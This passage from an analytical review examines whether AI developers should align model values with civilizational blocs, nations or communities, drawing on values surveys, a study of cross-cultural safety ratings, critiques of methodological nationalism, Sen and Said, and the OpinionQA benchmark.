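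That test covered zones that were already fairly well documented. Inglehart and Welzel explain that earlier surveys had largely neglected Islamic and African countries because of problems with funding, infrastructure and access. These are the regions where a developer would most need to borrow data from neighboring countries. If only a few countries in a zone have good surveys, the developer will use their values for all the others, and nobody will be able to check the result until those other countries are surveyed.

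The third argument for blocs is that values in different parts of the world have been moving apart. In *Worldwide divergence of values*, Jackson and Medvedev tested the older expectation that countries would converge on the values of Western democracies as they modernised. They analysed answers from 406,185 people in 76 national cultures, collected between 1981 and 2022. Differences between countries grew over that period, most of all on tolerance and self-expression, and especially between rich Western countries and the rest of the world. Geographical proximity also became a stronger predictor of similar values, and Jackson and Medvedev conclude that values have converged within regions.

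Both trends favour regional targets over a single global one. As regions move apart, the same default answers will suit fewer of them, and as neighbours become more alike, a shared regional target will fit each of them better. But neighbours that are becoming more alike may still not be similar. The study also found that countries with similar incomes per head held similar values throughout the 40 years, so a developer could argue for grouping countries by income instead.

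A geographical region is also not the same as a civilization. The English-speaking zone includes Britain and Australia, which are on opposite sides of the world, and the Latin American zone includes the Philippines. Evidence that neighbours are converging would support a bloc such as Southeast Asia, which cuts across several of Huntington's civilizations, but it does not directly support either of these zones.

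Regions can diverge even while moving in the same direction. *Cultures and Persons* describes research by Welzel in which support for emancipative values, such as freedom of choice and equality, rose in almost every country studied. It rose fastest in knowledge economies and slowest in traditional ones, a pattern that can widen the gaps between them. The World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) likewise reports a general movement towards secular and self-expression values, while countries and zones keep much the same relative positions.

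The announcement calls this movement "an emancipatory moral progression", which both describes it and judges it morally. A developer who agrees with that judgement has a reason not to match the current values of zones in the traditional and survival corner of the map. People can therefore use the map to argue either for respecting the differences between zones or for expecting them to shrink, and the survey data don't show which aim is right.

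### From the Moral Machine to safety ratings

Researchers were grouping countries by their views on AI before chatbots became common. The Moral Machine website asked visitors whom a self-driving car should spare when it could not avoid killing someone. "The Moral Machine Experiment" (2018) sorted 130 countries into three clusters by the similarity of their visitors' choices. The Western cluster contained North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster combined countries such as Japan and Taiwan with Muslim-majority countries such as Indonesia and Pakistan. The Southern cluster contained much of Latin America, as well as France and some places with historical ties to France. Visitors in the Eastern cluster had a weaker preference for sparing the young over the old than visitors in the other two.

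These clusters came from people's choices rather than from a list of civilizations, and they match Huntington's only loosely, since he would not have grouped Japan with Pakistan or France with Latin America. The visitors also chose to take part and were not representative of their countries, so the experiment is stronger evidence for broad patterns than for these three groups in particular.

Safety ratings provide a more direct test for chatbots. Developers pay people, known as raters, to judge whether a comment, conversation or image is harmful, and use the results to train and test models. If people from different zones judge the same material differently, raters from one part of the world will miss some of what others consider harmful.

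Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, searched 1,062 records for suitable datasets and found only eight that reported both the raters' demographics and where they came from. They assigned each rater to a zone by country, preferring country of birth or longest residence to country of current residence because recent immigrants may not yet have absorbed local values. They also preferred country of birth to nationality because people with several nationalities might report whichever earns them the most on a crowd-working platform.

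The researchers then had to separate several reasons for a rating. One person may be stricter than another, and one comment may be worse than another, whatever the raters' backgrounds. They used a multilevel model, a type of regression that estimates these influences together. For ratings on a scale, the version with both demographics and zones was

R_ij = β₀ + β_D·D_i + β_C·C_i + u_i + v_j + ε_ij.

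R_ij is the rating that person i gives item j. D_i is the person's age, gender and, where available, ethnicity. C_i is their cultural zone. The term u_i is the person's remaining tendency to be strict or lenient, v_j is how harmful people generally consider the item, and ε_ij is the remaining error. If people from one zone are stricter than others of the same age, gender and ethnicity, adding the zone should improve the predictions and reduce the unexplained variation between raters (the variance of u_i).

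| Dataset | What people rated | Did zones improve on demographics? | Change in rater variance | Items only one quadrant judged unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIVE | AI-generated images | No | +0.27% | 13.9% |
| CulturalFrames | Stereotypes in AI-generated images | Yes | −18.51% | Not tested |
| PRISM | Chatbot conversations | Yes | −1.11% | Not tested |
| DICES-990 | Chatbot conversations | Yes | −6.53% | 13.1% |
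| NLPositionality | Hate speech | No | −2.11% | 11.1% (1 of 9 items) |
| D3 | Offensive text | Yes | −4.82% | 10.9% |
| CREHate | Toxic text | Yes | −1.12% | 11.1% |
| Severity | Severity of harmful topics | Yes | −3.20% | 3.0% |

Zones improved the predictions in six of the eight datasets. In NLPositionality, one of the two exceptions, 97% of the raters came from a single zone, so zones could hardly have improved the predictions. Rater variance fell by 4.64% on average. When Saakyan and colleagues tested zones and demographics separately, each reduced the variance by about 5%, so knowing a rater's zone was about as useful as knowing their age, gender and ethnicity.

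This is good evidence that safety panels should include people from more than one part of the world. It is weaker evidence for treating a zone as having a set of values, because adding zones left about 95% of the unexplained difference between raters. The average reduction also depends heavily on CulturalFrames, and without that dataset it is about 2.7%. Raters from different cultures judged different items in CulturalFrames, so some of the apparent difference between zones could come from the items.

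These tests compared zones with demographics, not with countries. Each zone is a set of whole countries, so a researcher who knows a rater's country also knows the zone, and may learn more from the country than from the zone alone. The results therefore support using geography, but they cannot show that blocs are a better unit than nations. Any advantage of blocs would have to come from having more raters in each group.

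### Harms that only one quadrant notices

The last column of the table comes from a separate test that required larger groups than zones. Saakyan and colleagues divided the map into four quadrants by whether a country scores above or below zero on each axis. They then looked for items that exactly one quadrant would judge unsafe, because a panel without raters from that quadrant would probably label them safe.

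Suppose that n people from quadrant q rate an item and k of them call it unsafe. The researchers assumed at the start that every possible rate of "unsafe" judgements was equally likely. After the ratings, the quadrant's true rate follows a Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k) distribution. From this they calculated H_q, the probability that most people in the quadrant would call the item unsafe. The probability that quadrant q would do so alone is then

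S_q = H_q × Π (1 − H_r),

where the product covers every other quadrant r with enough raters. They counted an item as culturally sensitive if S_q was above 0.5 for one quadrant.

One such item was an angry comment about the Roman Catholic Church. All five raters from the traditional and self-expression quadrant found it offensive, while none of the eight from the secular and self-expression quadrant did. The formula gives H = 0.98 for the first group and 0.002 for the second. With only these two quadrants, S is about 0.98, so the disagreement is fairly clear despite the small number of raters.

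Many cases are less clear. The researchers required at least three raters from a quadrant. If two of three raters in one quadrant call an item unsafe and all three in another call it safe, S is 0.64, so two votes are enough for the item to count as culturally sensitive. This helps explain why the share of such items was roughly 10% in most of the datasets but only about 3% when the researchers raised the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7.

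Saakyan and colleagues calculated the 10% as a share of all items with enough ratings, including items that everyone considered safe. Yet they call it a false negative rate and, in their conclusion, describe it as the proportion of unsafe items that current datasets could miss. The share of unsafe items that a narrow panel would miss could be quite different.

The DIVE results are also puzzling because the dataset had the highest proportion of culturally sensitive items, yet zones did not improve predictions of its ratings once the model included demographics. This could happen if zones disagree about particular images but no zone is stricter overall. Alternatively, some of the disagreements may have come from chance or from demographic differences between small groups. For each item, the researchers excluded quadrants whose raters all had the same gender or age group (or, in DIVE and Severity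 only, the same ethnicity), but they acknowledge that this does not remove the problem.

They also tested whether language models could replace the human raters. They trained two models on the ratings and asked two others, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Nano, to answer as raters from each quadrant. On D3, the only dataset in this test with all four quadrants, the models did not consistently do better than a rule that always answers "unsafe". The trained models were more useful for finding items that quadrants might disagree on, so that people could then rate them. All four models were fairly small, so larger ones might do better.

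Saakyan and colleagues warn that their zones and quadrants are reductive, and that their map may encourage stigma against developing countries and cultural essentialism, the belief that members of a culture share a fixed nature. They acknowledge that using a country as a proxy for culture hides regional differences, and that a quadrant can combine very different places, such as Confucian countries and Orthodox Europe. They also warn against using group differences to draw conclusions about individuals, and against always siding with the group that considers something unsafe, since this could lead to censorship and needless refusals. They still consider country-based groups a necessary starting point until datasets record more about the raters.

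### Technocultures and civilizational states

Civilizations might also matter to AI through laws and institutions, even if their members disagree about values. Osoba (2020) adapted Huntington's thesis to technology in *Technocultural Pluralism*. He called a set of technologies and the culture around them a "technoculture," and predicted that the world would continue to have several.

Osoba's argument begins with privacy. Cultures differ on how much control individuals should have over their personal information, and these attitudes influence the law. The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, gives individuals considerable control, while Chinese practice gives more weight to collective purposes. Some countries also restrict the transfer of data abroad. These rules affect what data developers can use to train AI systems, so Osoba expected the systems to differ too. He admitted that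 this was a "less-than-ironclad" extrapolation from the persistence of cultural differences.

Osoba found that the popularity of social media platforms in 2016 roughly resembled Huntington's map, with separate clusters for China, Japan, Eastern Europe and much of the West. But he used "policy spheres of influence" as his units, rather than civilizations. A sphere is an area with a common regulator, such as a country, a state like California or a union like the EU, and it need not share a heritage. California adopted privacy rules similar to Europe's, for example, while Texas is a separate sphere in the same country. Osoba's argument therefore gives more support to jurisdictions than to civilizational blocs.

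The evidence from language models only partly fits his prediction. Countries do regulate AI differently, but their models have not simply acquired local values. Even the Chinese DeepSeek models had trouble representing China in Luther and Brown's tests. Local rules about data may have less influence when developers can train models on large amounts of text from elsewhere.

Some governments present their country as a civilizational state, meaning the heir and representative of an entire civilization. According to *AI Nationalism and the Multipolar Future*, an opinion article in E-International Relations, India's prime minister Narendra Modi and foreign minister Subrahmanyam Jaishankar often describe India in this way. The article reports that their government wants AI to reflect India's civilizational values, and links this aim to projects to digitise manuscripts and develop tools for Indian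 languages.

China's leader, Xi Jinping, similarly refers to "five thousand years of continuous civilization". E-International Relations describes a Chinese project to collect ancient inscriptions and texts for AI, and models that process classical writing. But many of the socialist values that Chinese rules require of AI are much younger than the civilization the Communist Party claims to represent.

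These projects could make models better at Indian languages or classical Chinese, which would be useful even to people who reject the idea of civilizational blocs. Developers can learn much less from them about what people value today, since an old manuscript doesn't show how a user in Mumbai or Shanghai thinks about divorce. In both countries, the proposed bloc also largely coincides with an existing state, so calling it a civilization mainly changes the justification for using it as the unit. A government that appeals to an ancient civilization can claim authority over values that its citizens never chose in a vote or expressed in a survey.

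Appeals to civilization can also leave out some of a country's citizens. E-International Relations describes India's approach as more pluralist than China's, but also as an attempt to align AI with a Hindu civilizational identity. India has a large Muslim population, and in Inglehart and Welzel's data Indian Hindus and Muslims had fairly similar values on both axes of the map. The survey evidence suggests that if India has a shared set of values, Muslims hold them as much as Hindus do.

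## The critique of nations and civilizations as containers of culture

A government that presents India as a Hindu civilization leaves out India's Muslim citizens, and any label for a whole country or region risks a similar omission. Since the 1970s, social scientists have argued that their own disciplines habitually treat each country as a container holding one society, one economy and one culture, and overlook whatever does not fit. Most of this criticism predates chatbots, but it applies closely to population matching. Huntington's critics have made a similar argument against treating civilizations as containers.

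### How the critique developed

The sociologist Herminio Martins coined the term "methodological nationalism" in a 1974 essay on time in sociological theory. He noticed that sociologists of nearly every school explained social change by forces within a society, and that by "society" they in effect meant the nation-state. Chernilo's *Methodological nationalism and the domestic analogy* quotes the passage, in which Martins calls the national community "the terminal unit and boundary condition" of social science.

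The term "methodological nationalism" echoes "methodological individualism", the view that social scientists should explain society through the decisions of individuals. Wimmer and Glick Schiller (2009), in *Methodological nationalism and beyond*, an article first published in 2002, apply it more broadly than that parallel suggests. They include scholars who openly name the nation as their basic unit, those who adopt the unit without noticing, and those who overlook nationalism altogether.

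Anthony Smith, a British scholar of nationalism, pointed out in 1983 that official statistics describe national populations, so research based on them takes the national society as its natural unit. But Smith himself traced modern nations back to much older ethnic communities, and Chernilo, in *The Critique of Methodological Nationalism*, counts him among those who treat nations as a given throughout history.

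These early critics objected to explaining each nation-state from the inside, as if it had developed alone. They still thought nation-states were important, since dozens of former colonies had just become states. Around 2000 the German sociologist Ulrich Beck made a bolder claim, that the world had changed so much that the nation-state no longer worked as a unit of analysis. *The Cosmopolitan Society and its Enemies* (Beck, 2002) describes a national view in which the borders of a culture, an economy, a legal system and a political community all coincide. Beck argued that these borders were ceasing to coincide. Social scientists kept using concepts built for the older arrangement, which he called "zombie categories" because they were dead but still in use.

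In *We Do Not Live in an Age of Cosmopolitanism*, Beck (2014) also distinguishes the "national outlook", people's belief that nations are the natural form of social life, from methodological nationalism, which is the same belief in a researcher. The national outlook does not logically require methodological nationalism. If a Brazilian thinks of herself as Brazilian before anything else, a survey should record that, but it doesn't follow that Brazil is the right group for averaging opinions of divorce.

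Beck's examples came largely from family life, such as couples of different nationalities and families who hire a carer from abroad. He thought a clash of cultures could take place within one person's life. Researchers who compare country averages cannot detect such a clash, because they first assign each person to one country.

Wimmer and Glick Schiller's *Methodological Nationalism, the Social Sciences, and the Study of Migration* (2003) gives the most detailed account of methodological nationalism. It distinguishes three modes, which often reinforce one another: ignoring nationalism, treating the nation-state as natural, and confining research to its territory.

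### Ignoring nationalism

Some of the most ambitious theories of modern society hardly mention nationalism. Marx, Durkheim, Weber and the American sociologist Talcott Parsons all expected national and ethnic feeling to fade as societies modernised. Marx described societies moving from feudalism through capitalism to communism, and others described them moving from traditional to modern, with nationalism at most a phase along the way. Yet Weber and Durkheim wrote just before or after nationalist wars.

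Wimmer and Glick Schiller partly blame the division of labour between disciplines. Historians studied nationalism and war in Europe, while anthropologists and later political scientists studied nation-building elsewhere. Sociologists studied modern industrial society and equated its limits with those of the nation-state, so few asked where those limits had come from.

Population matching can involve the same omission. A developer who treats Spain's average answers as a fact about Spanish culture leaves out how Spain's population formed. Ferdinand and Isabella expelled Muslims and Jews, and Henry VIII expelled Gypsies from England. Wimmer and Glick Schiller regard such expulsions as a constant feature of nation-building in Western Europe, although many people now associate them with the Balkans or Africa.

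This history is compatible with the survey evidence that people in the same country resemble one another. Akaliyski and colleagues compare national culture to a gravitational field, and a critic can accept the comparison but ask who created the resemblance. If governments used schools, courts and broadcasting to make people more alike, a national average partly reflects what those governments wanted people to value.

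Someone forecasting public opinion can disregard these origins. They matter more to a developer who wants to match a nation's values out of respect for its way of life, because the state may have imposed part of that way of life on people who had a different one. Being imposed does not disqualify a value, since parents also instil values in children who never chose them, and the children may later hold those values sincerely. But the history does undermine the idea that a people first agreed on their values and then formed a state to protect them.

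The Inglehart–Welzel map includes a question on national pride, so researchers who use the map treat nationalism as one more value that countries hold to different degrees. They do not ask how far nationalism helped create the countries they are comparing.

### Treating the nation-state as natural

In everyday empirical work, researchers more often take the nation-state for granted as their unit, a habit Wimmer and Glick Schiller call naturalization. They say this habit produced a "container model" in which a culture, a political system, an economy and a social group all share one border. Economists, for instance, have long distinguished a domestic economy from its external relations and treated the distinction as obvious.

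Their example from migration research is closer to population matching. Researchers usually compare immigrants with the national average for income, unemployment or number of children, and rarely with people of similar income or education. In studies that make the second comparison, immigrants often do better than the people they resemble.

Comparing group averages can make a difference in education look like a difference in culture. Suppose that graduates give divorce a 7 on the ten-point scale and everyone else gives it a 4, whether they are immigrants or native-born. If half of the native-born population but only a fifth of the immigrants have a degree, the native-born average is 5.5 and the immigrant average is 4.6. A researcher who compares the two averages will find a gap of 0.9 points between the cultures, although immigrants and native-born people with the same education give identical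 answers.

The same arithmetic applies to comparisons between two countries. An average that looks like national character may partly reflect how many people went to university, live in cities or are over 60. These demographic differences are unlikely to be the whole explanation, since Akaliyski and colleagues found that various groups from one country still clustered together. But a developer who sees only the two averages cannot tell how much of the gap is due to demographics.

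Treating nations as natural units also affects how much each person counts. Because Inglehart and Welzel worked from country averages, Estonia counts as much as India on their map, although India has about a thousand times as many people. Equal weights make sense for comparing countries, but a company with millions of Indian users and a few thousand Estonian ones has less reason to use them.

### Confining research to a territory

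A researcher can recognise that nations have a history and still look for it only inside their borders. Wimmer and Glick Schiller call this territorial limitation and find it in histories of the nation-state. English national identity developed partly through England's domination of Ireland, and French ideas of citizenship and civilization are linked to France's colonies. A historian who separates a country's internal affairs from its foreign relations will miss both connections.

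A national survey samples only people living in the country, so a woman who moved from Morocco to Brussels can appear in Belgium's sample but not in Morocco's. If she has no settled address, or no interviewer speaks a language she is comfortable with, she may not appear in Belgium's either.

Even when a survey includes a diaspora, its members barely affect the national average. Suppose they make up 3% of a country's residents and give an average answer of 4 on some question, while everyone else averages 7. The national average is 6.91. A model that matches it exactly will be 0.09 points from the majority's average and 2.91 points from the diaspora's. A developer also cannot simply use the average from the country the migrants left, because people who emigrate may have differed from those who stayed, and twenty years abroad may have changed their views.

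In a few countries the problem affects most of the population. The great majority of residents in the United Arab Emirates are foreigners, so a survey of residents and a survey of citizens would describe two different populations. A developer asked to match "Emirati values" would have to choose between them.

Prompts can have the same limit. Tao and colleagues asked models to answer as an average person born and living in a given country, which excludes anyone living outside their country of birth. Saakyan and colleagues' rule for assigning raters to cultural zones also gives each person a single location. Someone who grew up in Lagos and has spent fifteen years in Toronto might judge a comment differently from the people around them in either city.

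Territorial limits can also influence moral judgements. A political theorist writing for LSE (2017) discusses an American and a British politician who held that migration policy should serve people already in the national community. The theorist describes this as an ethical view strongly influenced by methodological nationalism, which the theorist calls "a cognitive bias". The idea that a chatbot should reflect the values of a country's citizens rests on a similar assumption, although foreign residents also use the chatbot. But explaining where a judgement comes from does not show that it is wrong. Someone could argue that citizens deserve priority because shared institutions bind them, and critics would have to answer that argument directly.

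### Why the habit persists, and what it hides

Researchers depend on national institutions. Wimmer and Glick Schiller point out that government departments produce almost all statistics, and funding bodies want solutions to national problems. In most countries, universities are linked to a national ministry that favours work of "national relevance". In their earlier article, Wimmer and Glick Schiller add that scholars find it extremely hard to get funding for research comparing several countries.

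Most AI researchers treat the nation as the unit of culture because of their data, not because they answer to an education ministry. Survey organisations rely on national censuses, and AI researchers download survey answers already labelled by country. Each step is reasonable, but together they turn a unit that suited a government's record-keeping into the definition of a culture, without anyone having argued for it.

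This unit fits migrants worst. In Wimmer and Glick Schiller's account, modern nationalism combined four ideas of a people: the sovereign who rules, the citizens with equal rights, the group whose members support one another, and the ethnic community with a shared culture. Migrants show that these need not coincide. A Turkish citizen who has worked in Germany for thirty years may have paid for other people's pensions all along without being able to vote in a federal election.

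"German values" can refer to the values of several populations. An argument from self-government concerns citizens, because they elect the legislature. An argument from cultural heritage concerns people who share that heritage, including some who live abroad. The survey data describe residents. A developer who uses one of these arguments to justify aligning a model with German values, but takes the data from a different population, has not matched the values they intended to.

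Scholars have not always treated people who cross a border as a special case. France abolished passport and visa requirements in 1861, and most of Europe followed. In the 1880s, Ernst Ravenstein published the first systematic analysis of migration, which applied the same laws to people moving from a village to a town and people moving to another country. After the First World War, governments introduced much stricter permits and border controls, and sociologists in Chicago began to describe migrants as uprooted from one society and transplanted into another. *Contesting crisis narratives amidst climatic breakdown* similarly argues that the modern order of nation-states emerged long after the 1648 Treaty of Westphalia, its traditional starting point, and developed together with empires.

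Huntington also emphasised that nation-states were fairly recent, and concluded that older and larger civilizations mattered more. Critics of methodological nationalism conclude instead that if particular events produced the present division of the world into nation-states, researchers need a reason to use that division for each question they ask. They would also need a reason to use civilizations.

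### How AI researchers have made the point

In *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens*, AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) applied the critique to benchmarks, the standard tests that researchers use to judge what models know about culture. They read a small selection of benchmarks closely, looking for six problems. The paper gives the number as 20, but its table lists 21.

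| Problem | What the makers of the benchmark do | Benchmarks affected, of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Platform bias | Use sources such as Reddit and Wikipedia, whose contributors are mostly Western, urban and male | 20 |
| Annotators as representatives | Let a few people speak for a whole group | 16 |
| Moral simplification | Reduce moral judgement to rating scales or yes-or-no answers | 7 |
| Nation-state as culture | Treat a country's borders as the borders of a culture | 6 |
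| Assumed consensus | Take the majority's answer as the correct one | 6 |
| Lack of context | Remove the history and circumstances from a question | 4 |

Six of the 21 benchmarks have the problem of nation-states, but several of the others could hardly have had it. BBQ and Social Bias Frames, for example, test for stereotypes about social groups and do not compare countries. The count also leaves out NormAd, a benchmark about etiquette in 75 countries. The problem is therefore probably more common among tests that do compare countries than the table suggests. The researchers picked the benchmarks by hand, so the figures do not describe the whole field.

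The critique's examples include errors about single nations and errors about larger blocs. SeaExam, a test about Southeast Asia, attributes norms to whole countries with phrases such as "In Chinese culture", and puts Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand under one label. LLM-GLOBE treats Arabic as a sign of Middle Eastern culture, which would misclassify many Arabic speakers in Paris or Detroit. Combining three countries, or all speakers of a language, is an error about blocs, so a researcher who stops using the nation as a unit can still make it.

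AlKhamissi and colleagues accept that the national category remains useful for regulation, but they recommend treating it as "one layer among many", beside local, diasporic and transnational ties. They also propose testing how people use an idea such as freedom, kinship or authority in different settings. A test about authority in Egypt might include a court ruling, a sermon, a protest leaflet and a quarrel between a father and daughter.

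Such a test would show disagreements that an average hides, but it would be harder to score because the four sources might support four different answers. The researchers would keep the disagreement in the data. They have not shown that models tested this way serve people better, and they acknowledge that their study does not examine real-world effects.

Schmer-Galunder (2026) makes a more radical objection in *Culture in the Code*. She doubts that researchers can extract values from people in any group, because values emerge through social practice. Her example is the anthropologist Clifford Geertz's study of cockfights in Bali, where men bet large sums on birds that were likely to lose. The bets looked irrational to an outsider, but they expressed loyalty and protected a man's standing. A survey asking these men whether gambling was justifiable would have revealed little of this.

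If she is right, replacing countries with smaller groups will not solve the problem, because a questionnaire removes the context from a village's answers just as it does from a nation's. Anthropology is also a flawed alternative. Schmer-Galunder notes that anthropologists developed many of their concepts while classifying peoples for colonial administrations. Wimmer and Glick Schiller add that anthropologists, much like nationalists, often assumed that each culture was uniform and rooted in one territory.

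### Sen and Said on civilizations

Cultural zones inherit the problems of national averages. Civilizations have a further problem, because people who defend them as units often claim that a person's civilization is their deepest identity. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen rejected that claim in *Identity and Violence* (2006).

Sen observed that everyone belongs to many groups. The same woman can be an American citizen of Caribbean origin, a Christian, a liberal, a vegetarian and a schoolteacher at the same time. Which of these affiliations matters most depends on the situation. Her religion may matter most when she marries, and her profession when her union calls a strike. Sen rejected the belief that one affiliation overrides all the others and that people discover it rather than decide how important it is.

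He thought this belief was dangerous as well as false. As a boy in Dhaka in 1944, he saw Kader Mia, a Muslim day labourer who had been fatally stabbed by Hindu rioters. Mia had come into a hostile area to look for work because his family had nothing to eat. Most victims of the riots, Hindu and Muslim, were poor labourers like him, but their killers saw them only as Hindus or Muslims.

Sen objected both to people who expect civilizations to fight and to people who call for friendly dialogue between them, because both begin by sorting humanity into a few categories. His objection to the second group bears most directly on AI. A developer who gives each civilization its own respectful chatbot wants peace between civilizations, but still has to assign every user to a single civilization.

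The literary scholar Edward Said replied to Huntington in his essay "The Clash of Ignorance" (2001). One of his main points was that Huntington neglected conflict within civilizations, where people argue about what their own tradition means. Said cited the Pakistani writer Eqbal Ahmad, who accused religious extremists of reducing Islam to a penal code and discarding its humanism, art and intellectual life. Ahmad and the extremists belonged to the same civilization in Huntington's classification, but they disagreed about Islam itself.

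Said also argued that civilizations have always borrowed from one another. Medieval and Renaissance Europe drew on Islamic science and philosophy, so a civilization that Huntington placed outside the West had helped to form it. Sen similarly observed that the Mughal emperor Akbar was defending religious freedom in India in the 1590s, while the Inquisition was still persecuting heretics in Europe. A developer who regards tolerance as a Western value, and makes a model less tolerant for users elsewhere, would be ignoring part of those users' history.

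### Whether blocs survive the criticism

The force of these arguments depends on how a developer uses a bloc. A developer might treat it as a moral unit, so that a civilization's values have a rightful claim on how a model should treat its members, or as a statistical grouping, which only needs to help predict what people think.

Sen's argument badly damages the moral claim. If a feminist in Senegal asks a chatbot for advice about her marriage and it follows the average values of the African-Islamic zone, its developer has decided that her civilization matters more than her feminism, a decision Sen would leave to her. Said's point about internal conflict adds another problem, because a developer who adopts the majority's view of what a civilization stands for is taking a side when its members disagree.

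Communitarian philosophers would object that Sen makes identity too much a matter of choice. People grow up inside traditions that shape what they are able to value, and they often experience a religion or a homeland as something they found rather than chose. This describes many lives fairly, but it is no reason to rank a civilization above the family, language, village and nation that also shape a child. If an adult does put her civilization first, a chatbot can respect that because she has told it so.

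The critique is weaker against the statistical use of blocs. A person's bloc can help to predict their opinions even if it is only one fact among many, just as their age can. Zones helped to predict most of the safety ratings that Saakyan and colleagues analysed. Civilizations can also remain different despite exchange between them, as languages remain distinct after borrowing words for centuries. Jackson and Medvedev found that countries' values moved further apart during four decades of growing contact.

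Sen and Said still give researchers a reason to expect weak predictions from a bloc used alone, because people within it differ by sex, class, education and degree of belief. Researchers would need survey data to measure how weak the predictions are. A developer should also be able to drop a statistical grouping whenever another works better, which is difficult if its name suggests a shared essence. The name "African-Islamic" sounds like an explanation of why people in the zone think as they do. The grouping would predict their answers equally well if researchers called it "Group 4", and nobody would then think that people in the zone were obliged to conform to it.

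### Replies to the critics

The sociologist Daniel Chernilo has been the most persistent critic of the case against methodological nationalism. He agrees that the problem is real but thinks the debate has become confused. In 2011, he described a paradox in which nobody admits to methodological nationalism, yet scholars find it everywhere, including in each other's attempts to escape it. Akaliyski and colleagues have since openly defended nations as units of culture, but they rely on survey evidence and do not claim that nations are the natural form of human society.

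Chernilo doubts in particular that the founders of sociology were guilty of methodological nationalism. Their critics contradict one another, since Wimmer and Glick Schiller say that classical theorists ignored the nation-state, while others say that they treated it as natural. In *Classical sociology and the nation-state*, Chernilo (2008) argues that sociologists have accepted the charge for over thirty years without good reason, and offers a new reading of classical authors such as Marx.

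Chernilo also warns against projecting the twentieth-century nation onto earlier writers. When the Italian philosopher Giambattista Vico wrote about nations in the eighteenth century, he did not mean modern national states. He cites the sociologist Norbert Elias, who thought Europe's upper classes before the French Revolution probably felt closer to their counterparts abroad than to the lower classes at home.

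This defence is fairly convincing as intellectual history, but it does not help a benchmark that equates countries with cultures. Whether Marx took the nation-state for granted has no bearing on whether SeaExam did. Elias's example even supports the critics, because it suggests that class would have been a better guide than country to a French nobleman's loyalties in 1750.

Chernilo's other contribution, which is more useful for judging AI research, is to separate ten arguments that people combine under the label "methodological nationalism". The boldest is that the rise of nation-states explains the rise of modern society. Others hold that the nation-state contains all of social life, or that the world divides naturally into nearly 200 units of the same kind. Population matching does not depend on the historical claim. It comes closest to the claim about units, since researchers give each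 country one row in a table and one point on a map. They can do this for convenience without believing that the division is natural, but they go wrong when they interpret the result as though it were.

Chernilo also objects to Beck and other theorists of globalization combining a criticism of concepts with a prediction that the nation-state was in decline. *World Risk Society and Constructing Cosmopolitan Realities* defends Beck, saying that he thought the role of nation-states had changed and did not assume that they were ending. The criticism does not depend on the prediction, because nation-states could become more powerful and still be poor containers for their residents' values.

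Wimmer and Glick Schiller also warned that scholars who escape methodological nationalism may drift into "methodological fluidism", in which borders hardly matter and the migrant with ties to several countries becomes the model of human life. But according to the United Nations, only about 304 million people, less than 4% of the world's population, lived outside their country of birth in 2024. A developer who designed a chatbot around migrants would misunderstand most of its users.

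Studies of migrants can replace the nation with another container, the diaspora. Wimmer and Glick Schiller observed that researchers who follow a diaspora across several countries often imagine it as a single organic whole and overlook its divisions of class, gender, region and politics. Huntington's "Sinic" civilization, which includes Chinese communities abroad, has the same weakness. A shopkeeper in Jakarta and a software engineer in Vancouver may both have Chinese ancestors but agree on very little.

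National borders also have effects that don't depend on how researchers study culture. They determine which court hears a divorce, who inherits a house and whether a daughter needs her father's permission to marry. A chatbot has to know these laws to give useful advice on these matters, even to someone who rejects the values behind them. Many people also care deeply about their nation. Wimmer and Glick Schiller point out that poor and powerless people, including immigrants, often express their demands for justice and equality in nationalist terms.

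## Communities and identities as the unit

People who love their country also belong to churches, professions and online forums, where they often learn how to judge a marriage or a colleague's conduct. Some AI researchers want developers to pay more attention to such groups, but they have different kinds of groups in mind. A developer could align a model with an identity category such as Catholics or women, a community whose members share practices, or a public assembled to write rules for the model.

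| | Identity category | Community | Assembled public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who belongs | Everyone with a given attribute, or a combination of attributes | People who take part in shared practices, often across borders | People whom the organisers select |
| Who speaks | Survey respondents, whose answers researchers add up | Members, or annotators and experts who stand in for them | The participants, by voting or discussion |
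| What the model is given | A label in the prompt, or the category's survey answers | Examples of the community's language and judgements | Written rules |

The same word can refer to an identity category, a community or a group of invited participants. "Muslims" may mean everyone who selects that religion in a survey, the congregation of a mosque in Bradford, or twenty Muslims whom a company invites to discuss its chatbot. Most people in the survey category have never met. The congregation has teachers, committees and old quarrels, while the twenty participants may have only their religion in common.

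Supporters of all three proposals can argue that these groups are closer to everyday life than a nation or a civilization is. A researcher can ask members of a congregation why an answer offends them, but cannot question a whole civilization, such as the Confucian zone, in this way. These groups can also include people who are missing from national samples or outnumbered in them, such as a diaspora spread over several countries.

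### Identity categories in opinion surveys

An influential early test of identity categories came from Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* They built OpinionQA, a dataset of 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 polls by the Pew Research Center in the United States. It compares a model's answers with those of 60 demographic groups, such as Democrats or people aged 65 and over. The score for model m and group G is

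A(m, G) = (1/n) Σ [1 − W(P_m, P_G) / (N − 1)],

where the sum runs over n questions, W is the Wasserstein distance between the two sets of answers, and N is the number of options. A score of 1 means a perfect match.

The researchers tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, all now long out of date. Each of the 60 groups resembled the American population more closely than any model did. Models trained only on internet text came closest to people who were moderate, lower-income, and Protestant or Catholic. OpenAI's models that were further trained on human feedback came closer to liberal, educated and wealthy people. For example, text-davinci-003 scored 0.72 for liberals and 0.66 for very conservative people.

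The same model typically gave a single answer, such as approval of Joe Biden, a probability above 99%. Democrats' own answers vary far more. This was an early example of flattening, in which a model's answers for a group vary less than the members' own answers.

Santurkar and colleagues also tried to steer the models towards the views of 22 groups on 500 contentious questions. They identified the group through the answer to an earlier survey question, a short biography or an instruction to pretend to be a member, and kept whichever worked best for each question. Most models moved somewhat closer to the groups' views, but those that had matched some groups better than others still did.

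Later work has had more success by training models on survey data. In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) trained models on about 70,000 pairings of a question with a subpopulation's answers, covering 3,362 questions, to help pollsters design surveys. This reduced the gap between predicted and real answers by up to 46%, and also worked for surveys and subpopulations the models had not seen.

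Santurkar and colleagues described their dataset as a way to find failures and warned developers against optimising for it. A default model cannot match both Democrats and Republicans on abortion, and some groups hold views, such as racist ones, that developers should not copy.

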